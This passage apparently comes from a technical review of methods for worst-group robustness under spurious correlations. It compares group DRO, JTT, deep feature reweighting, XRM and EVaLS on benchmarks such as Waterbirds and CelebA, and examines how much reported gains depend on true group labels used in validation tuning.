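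Group labels did not help on ImagenetBG, a benchmark with nine object classes that tests whether classifiers rely on the background. Results across four training steps and three sources of labels ranged from 77.2% to 79.5%, and most differences were no larger than the variation between runs. Group DRO with the true labels reached 78.2%, compared with 78.4% for ERM without group labels.

These results don't show why the labels didn't help. Reweighting can only correct an imbalance among groups in the training data, so it shouldn't help if the low accuracy has another cause. *Change is Hard* (Yang et al.) tested 20 algorithms on 12 datasets and found that they improved accuracy when training and test data differed in some ways but not in others. COMPAS, where true labels also brought no gain, may be another case in which imbalance isn't the main problem.

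Labels can also be accurate but divide the data by the wrong attribute. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) compares several ways of defining groups on datasets including CelebA and CivilComments. With both group DRO and resampling, some definitions improved on the baseline, while others lowered worst-group accuracy and widened the gap between the best and worst groups.

### Retraining the last layer with group labels

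Deep feature reweighting, the method that LaBonte and colleagues built on, assumes that a network has learned the features it needs even when it fails on a minority group. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) introduced the method in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. To test the assumption, they trained ERM models on several versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird, then measured worst-group accuracy on normal test images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

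| Training images | Normal test images | Grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| background matches for 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| background matches for 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| background matches for 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The third network was trained without any minority images. It misclassifies most of the worst group on normal images, but it recognises birds on grey backgrounds almost as well as a network trained only on images with grey backgrounds.

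These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which may be the source of many of their bird features. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images with a handwritten digit above a second picture. The second picture determined the class, and the digit was the spurious attribute. When the digit matched the class in every training image, the networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Logistic regression on their internal features could still identify the second picture well if it showed a digit or a piece of clothing, but less well if it showed a car or truck. When the digit matched the class in 99% of the training images, logistic regression worked well for all three kinds of picture.

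Kirichenko and colleagues tested deep feature reweighting by retraining the last layer on ten random balanced subsets of the validation data and averaging the resulting layers. The table compares its worst-group accuracy with that of other methods, using published figures for subsampling and group DRO.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
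| group subsampling, whole network | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | n/a |
| deep feature reweighting | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

On MultiNLI, deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer on balanced data, does almost six points better than training the whole network on a balanced subsample. Its features come from the full training set, so only the last layer has to learn from a small one. Subsampling may therefore lose accuracy mostly because the network learns its features from too few examples. The comparison isn't exact, because deep feature reweighting also trains on validation data that subsampling uses only to choose settings.

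Kirichenko and colleagues found that retraining the last layer on examples the network had already seen worked significantly worse than retraining it on held-out examples. This fits the memorisation account, since a network's features for its own training examples may already separate the classes almost perfectly. Hill and colleagues similarly point out that the features of held-out examples do not collapse into tight clusters by class.

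Retraining can also reduce reliance on the background when the new data break the correlation. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet-trained network on nine classes of objects. After retraining on ordinary photographs, the network was 92% accurate on objects without a background but only 86% accurate on objects with randomly exchanged backgrounds. Retraining instead on images with exchanged backgrounds improved accuracy on both, and on objects placed in front of paintings.

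Last-layer retraining is less successful when the minority groups are tiny. Delzer and Bender (2026) ran experiments, most with only eight training images in the smallest group, and found that group DRO usually gave larger gains than deep feature reweighting. But group DRO also made the models less confident and sometimes lowered accuracy on the majority groups. Two methods that don't reweight groups generally improved accuracy more: RR-ClArC, which penalises a network for responding to the spurious attribute, and CFKD, which trains it on altered images.

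## How much of the gain comes from true group labels in the validation set

Whether group labels have much effect on a large network depends on regularisation and early stopping, which researchers usually tune using the true group labels in the validation set. High worst-group accuracy may therefore come as much from those labels as from the inferred groups.

### Tuning for average accuracy instead

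Liu and colleagues tuned three methods twice, once for worst-group accuracy on the validation set and once for average accuracy. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| LfF | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
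| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

When tuned for average accuracy, all three do worse than the ERM baseline, which scored 72.6% and 47.2%. That comparison is unfair, because true group labels also chose the settings of the baseline. Liu and colleagues don't report ERM tuned for average accuracy, but the ERM models that Sagawa and colleagues trained with standard settings can stand in for it:

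| | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, JTT | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| settings chosen without worst-group accuracy | 60.0% | 62.5% | 41.1% | 40.6% |
| settings chosen by worst-group accuracy | 72.6% | 86.7% | 47.2% | 81.1% |

In the first row, JTT adds 2.5 points on Waterbirds and nothing on CelebA. In the second, it adds 14 and 34 points. Most of the gain therefore appears only when a method has both inferred groups and validation labels, so it can't be divided cleanly between the two. The comparison is rough because the figures come from two papers. It also changes with a wider search, which brought Idrissi and colleagues' ERM baseline alone to 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA.

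The Waterbirds result also depends on how the average is computed. Backgrounds are balanced in the validation and test sets, so a plain average gives the minority groups half the weight. Liu and colleagues report an average test accuracy of 97.3% for their ERM model, which matches its group accuracies weighted by each group's share of the training set. A plain average over the test set would be 85.9%. If they computed the validation average in the same way, the minority groups had only 5% of the weight during tuning, and tuning on a plain average might have done much less harm. GEORGE's accuracy likewise rose by seven points without such reweighting.

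Waterbirds is a lenient test of methods that claim to need no group labels, because its validation set is balanced. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* includes a version of its method that selects models by mean validation accuracy on Waterbirds, and cautions that this balance probably improves the result.

### A better error set or a better final model?

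Tuning can improve JTT's error set through the first model's stopping epoch and regularisation. It can also improve the final model through that model's regularisation, stopping point and upweighting factor. Liu and colleagues' test doesn't separate these effects, because both models share a learning rate and an $\ell_2$ penalty. Tuning for average accuracy typically led to a weaker penalty and longer training.

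Swapping the error sets between the two tuned runs would separate the effect of group labels on the error set from their effect on the final model's settings. One test would use the error set from the run tuned for average accuracy to train the final model with the settings tuned for worst-group accuracy, and a second would do the reverse. Liu and colleagues did not run these tests, and no later paper seems to have done so for JTT, but several experiments change one step while holding the other fixed.

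Regularisation of the final model can greatly change worst-group accuracy, even when the groups stay the same. When Sagawa and colleagues trained with true groups on CelebA, a stronger penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 41.1% to 86.7%. This gain is larger than the drop JTT suffered when tuned for average accuracy, so poor regularisation could explain JTT's CelebA result even if its error set was good. On Waterbirds, group DRO reached 76.9% without the strong penalty, while JTT tuned for average accuracy reached only 62.5%. A worse error set probably explains part of JTT's loss there, though group DRO and JTT also use their groups differently.

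The stopping epoch of the first model matters too, but it can't explain the Waterbirds drop by itself. Liu and colleagues searched only 40, 50 and 60 epochs, all within the range where the final model did well. But with a higher learning rate and a weaker penalty, the first model may fit nearly every training image by epoch 40, leaving few mistakes to upweight.

Pezeshki and colleagues also found that accuracy can depend on how the inference step is tuned. On Waterbirds, earlier methods could reach 79% if the first model's training stopped at exactly the right moment, and 68% otherwise. Learning to split searches for a division of the data that makes a model trained on one part fail on the other. Changing two of its settings moved the final accuracy by up to seven points in either direction, even though the group DRO step stayed the same. XRM was less sensitive to its settings. With group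 DRO's settings fixed, many combinations of learning rate and weight decay for XRM's two networks gave nearly the best result.

### How many labelled examples tuning needs

Liu and colleagues also shrank the validation set, keeping its true labels:

| Share of validation set used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| all | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| 1/5 | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| 1/10 | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| 1/20 | 76.0% | 82.2% |

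On Waterbirds, 119 validation images with group labels were enough to tune JTT. With half as many, the validation set has only about seven waterbirds on land, so a single error changes the measured accuracy on that group by 14 points, and JTT's worst-group test accuracy falls by 11 points. A small labelled set can be enough because it is used only to choose among a few settings.

Searching over more models requires more group labels in the validation set. Delzer and Bender had only two minority examples in theirs, and they note that an extensive search may find a model that gets both right by chance. They saw this problem with P-ClArC, a method that removes the direction of a spurious attribute from a network's features. The model with the highest validation score reached 76.6% on the test set, averaged over groups, while a version that differed only in how it estimated the direction would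 have reached 81.1%.

In *ShakyPrepend* (2026), a paper on learning with many groups, training on 26,000 points and tuning for the worst group gave a lower worst-group loss than tuning for the total loss. With 260 points, it sometimes gave a higher one. When there are many groups, *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) recommends tuning for the average accuracy of the few worst, because the accuracy of the single worst group varies so much. Tuning for the worst three raised worst-group accuracy on the test set.

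### Choosing by the worst class

Worst-class accuracy can be computed without group labels. In *Change is Hard*, Yang and colleagues tested it as a rule for when to stop training. They applied several rules to the same training runs and compared the resulting worst-group accuracy with that of an oracle that always picks the best checkpoint. The CheXpert dataset in the table consists of chest X-rays.

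| Stopping rule | CelebA | CivilComments | MetaShift | CheXpert | Average of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| highest worst-class accuracy | −5.0 | −3.2 | −1.5 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| highest class-balanced accuracy | −4.4 | −3.5 | −1.7 | −1.3 | −2.7 |
| highest overall accuracy | −18.6 | −13.7 | −1.9 | −30.9 | −15.0 |

Worst-class accuracy works well when the main problem is that a model neglects a rare class, as on CheXpert. It is less informative about a small group within a class, because the accuracy of a class is the average of its groups' accuracies, weighted by their sizes. If men are 6% of the blond faces, raising their accuracy by ten points raises the accuracy of the blond class by only 0.6 points. On Waterbirds, half of the validation waterbirds are on land, so the same improvement for that group would raise the validation accuracy of the waterbird class by five points.

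Yang and colleagues also used worst-class accuracy to choose all the settings of each method. Doing this without true group labels in the validation set lowered worst-group accuracy by less than two points, averaged over methods and datasets. The inferred groups may not be the reason the drop was so small. With this tuning, JTT was 2.1 points better than ERM on Waterbirds, but 1.3 points worse on MultiNLI, 9.3 worse on CelebA and 12.2 worse on CivilComments. Over all twelve datasets, JTT averaged 60.1% and ERM 59.9%. Deep feature reweighting, which in this setting balances only the classes, had the highest average, at 66.2%.

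### Comparing methods without any true group labels

Pezeshki and colleagues compared XRM with other methods, with and without true group labels in the validation set. They trained ERM (the version without labels), XRM and group DRO themselves and took the results for the other methods from earlier papers.

| Method | Validation labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
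| LfF | true groups | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 50.3% | published |
| LfF | none | 75.0% | 53.0% | 57.3% | 42.2% | published |
| EIIL | true groups | 78.7% | 77.8% | 70.0% | 67.0% | published |
| EIIL | none | 64.5% | 41.7% | 64.7% | n/a | published |
| JTT | true groups | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 64.3% | published |
| JTT | none | 71.2% | 48.3% | 65.1% | 51.0% | published |
| ERM | none | 66.4% | 54.3% | 67.9% | 67.2% | new runs |
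| learning to split | none | 86.1% | 83.3% | 72.1% | n/a | published |
| bias amplification | none | 89.1% | 80.1% | 70.8% | 79.3% | published |
| XRM with group DRO | none | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.1% | 72.2% | new runs |
| group DRO (true training groups) | true groups | 86.5% | 88.3% | 73.4% | 73.8% | new runs |

JTT's two rows come from different experiments. The row without validation labels matches the results in *Change is Hard*, while the other matches those of Liu and colleagues on every dataset except CivilComments. The 33-point drop on CelebA without the labels therefore also reflects changes in code and search range. The tuning test by Liu and colleagues is cleaner evidence that JTT depends on the labels, although it tunes on average accuracy, which is a worse substitute for worst-group accuracy than worst-class accuracy is.

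XRM is the best evidence that good results don't require true group labels. Its average over the four datasets is within 0.1 points of group DRO with true group labels in both training and validation. Bias amplification, which strengthens the first model's reliance on the spurious attribute, averages only 0.6 points less than XRM. But bias amplification's 79.3% on CivilComments is higher than the result with true groups, so that figure may come from a different set-up.

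XRM's groups served both to train the final model and to choose its settings, so these results don't separate the two uses. The ERM runs do, because only the selection criterion changes:

| Criterion for choosing ERM's settings | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| worst class | 66.4 ± 0.9% | 54.3 ± 2.7% | 67.9 ± 2.0% | 67.2 ± 1.3% | 64.2 ± 1.0% |
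| worst XRM group | 66.4 ± 0.9% | 58.6 ± 3.8% | 69.1 ± 1.9% | 64.7 ± 9.8% | 71.7 ± 2.1% |
| worst true group | 66.4 ± 0.9% | 55.1 ± 1.8% | 72.0 ± 1.2% | 74.0 ± 0.5% | 69.8 ± 3.3% |

The groups XRM inferred were about as useful as the true ones on MetaShift, but clearly worse on CivilComments. Pezeshki and colleagues ran each of ten combinations of settings once, chose the best one, and then repeated it ten times. The standard deviations therefore leave out the luck involved in choosing the settings.

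### What inferred groups need to get right

A selection criterion only has to put the candidate models in the right order. Let $W(\theta)$ be a model's true worst-group accuracy and $\hat W(\theta)$ its accuracy on the worst inferred group. Suppose that for every candidate

$$\big|\hat W(\theta)-(a+b\,W(\theta))\big|\le\varepsilon,\qquad b>0.$$

Then the model with the highest $\hat W$ is at most $2\varepsilon/b$ below the best candidate in true worst-group accuracy. The constant $a$ drops out, so this bound holds even if $a$ makes the inferred score far too high or too low. A small $b$ makes the criterion more sensitive to noise because it shrinks the true differences between models in $\hat W$.

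The base-rate example from Waterbirds shows how many wrong labels this allows. The inferred group "waterbirds on land" had a precision of 32%. Suppose a validation set has the training proportions, the group classifier's errors are random, and the choice is between two models:

| Accuracy on | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| true waterbirds on land | 60% | 85% |
| true waterbirds on water | 96% | 90% |
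| all waterbirds | 94.2% | 89.7% |
| inferred waterbirds on land | 84.5% | 88.4% |
| inferred waterbirds on water | 95.8% | 90.0% |

We would select A by average accuracy but B, the better model, by accuracy on the worst inferred group, even though two thirds of that group's images don't belong there. The 25-point difference between the models shrinks to four points in the inferred group. If B were right on fewer than 84% of the waterbirds on water, the false positives would lead us to select A instead.

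*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) formalises a stricter kind of agreement. It bounds a model's loss on the worst inferred group and shows that the bound carries over to the true groups if each true group's distribution is close to that of a matching inferred group. The inferred groups in the Waterbirds example could fail this condition badly and still lead to the right choice.

### EVaLS: selection with weakly matching groups

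Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, tested inferred groups as a selection criterion. Their method, EVaLS (environment-based validation and loss-based sampling), starts from a network trained with ERM and splits the validation data in half:

1. In one half, take the $k$ examples with the highest loss and the $k$ with the lowest loss from each class, and retrain the last layer on them.
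2. In the other half, infer two environments with EIIL and combine them with the class labels.
3. Choose $k$ and the strength of a penalty on the last layer's weights by accuracy on the worst inferred group.

They compared this with the same training procedure and three other ways of dividing the second half:

| Groups used for selection | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| true groups | 89.4 ± 0.3% | 84.6 ± 1.6% | 83.5 ± 1.7% |
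| EIIL's environments | 88.4 ± 3.1% | 85.3 ± 0.4% | 82.1 ± 0.9% |
| correct and wrong predictions of a random last layer | 88.7 ± 1.0% | 78.1 ± 5.1% | 82.4 ± 3.2% |
| correct and wrong predictions of the ERM model | 82.1 ± 1.2% | 48.4 ± 11.6% | 79.2 ± 2.9% |

EIIL's environments did about as well as true groups, although they matched those groups weakly. Within the blond class on CelebA, the share of men differed by only 14 percentage points between the two environments. A random last layer also worked quite well, presumably because the network's features already partly separate the groups.

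Selecting models by their accuracy on the validation examples that the ERM model misclassifies failed on CelebA. Ghaznavi and colleagues suggest that some of these examples are mislabelled or corrupted images, in which case the criterion rewards models for predicting the wrong labels. As in training, errors in the inferred groups are therefore more harmful when they depend on the example's loss. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) nevertheless proposes a similar criterion. It groups validation examples by their true class and a biased model's prediction, then chooses settings by the average or lowest accuracy over these groups.

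EVaLS is also an easier test than JTT, because a poor selection criterion can't lower its accuracy as much as it lowered JTT's. The best and worst settings in the EVaLS search differ by about 10 points of validation worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 16 on CelebA. Selection with EIIL's environments worked less well for automatic feature reweighting, which scored 82.6% on Waterbirds and 72.5% on CelebA, compared with published results of 90.4% and 82.0% with true validation groups. Deep feature reweighting lost less than three points on either dataset.

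On CivilComments and MultiNLI, EIIL's environments hardly separated the groups. In the classes that Ghaznavi and colleagues report, the share of minority examples differed between environments by about one or two percentage points. The researchers did not use EVaLS on these datasets.

Selection with true labels can also go wrong if the labels cover only one of several spurious attributes. Ghaznavi and colleagues built a dataset with two such attributes and gave the methods labels for only one. When the unlabelled attribute matched the class for 95% of the images, selection with the true labels gave a worst-group accuracy of 48.5%, compared with 51.2% for selection with EIIL's environments. At weaker correlations, the gap was similar but smaller than the variation between runs.

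### Later methods and current practice

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* uses accuracy on its own inferred groups to decide how deep to make its model and when to stop training. To avoid reacting to noise, it stops adding depth only when the score falls more than

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p^*(1-p^*)}{n_{\text{worst}}}}$$

below the best score so far, $p^*$, where $n_{\text{worst}}$ is the size of the worst inferred group. With 100 examples and a best score of 80%, the tolerance is about eight points. On U-MNIST, the inferred validation score was only 78%, but the true worst-group accuracy on the test set was 93.7%. The score was far too low in absolute terms and ranked models less reliably there, yet it still led to a good model.

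ProME uses the true validation group labels to retrain the last layer as well as to choose the model. Wang and colleagues save several checkpoints, retrain the last layer of each on group-balanced validation data, and then compare their worst-group accuracies, because a checkpoint that looks poor before retraining may have the best features. ProME's average worst-group accuracy is 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to labels, although the earlier results are published figures from different protocols. Since the retraining uses true labels, this gain is weak evidence about the quality of ProME's inferred groups.

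Recent comparisons still differ in how they use validation labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects every method's checkpoint by true worst-group accuracy, even for methods that use no group labels in training. *Rank2Replace* (2026) selects every method by the sum of balanced accuracy and macro F1 (the mean of the per-class F1 scores). Each rule treats the methods within a comparison equally, but worst-group accuracies obtained under different rules are not comparable.
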